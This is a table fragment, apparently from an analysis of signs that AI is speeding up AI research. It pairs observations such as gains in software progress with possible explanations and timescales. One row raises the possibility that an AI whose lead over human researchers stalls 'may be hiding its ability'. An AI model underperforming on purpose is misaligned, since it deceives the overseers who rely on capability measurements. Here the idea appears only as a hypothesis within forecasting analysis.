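| A hundred times the AI labour on the same chips gives about ten times the research output | Months | Labour can largely replace chips | The team may be using up easy gains or borrowing ideas from others | Inference |
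| Software progress speeds up for four quarters while staff and research chips grow at their old rates | Months | Each improvement is helping to find the next | The company may be catching up with its rivals | Inference from a measure that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose |
| AI passes the best human researchers, but its lead then stops growing | Years | Its research judgement may have stopped improving | The tasks may be too easy to show a larger lead, or the AI may be hiding its ability | Inference |
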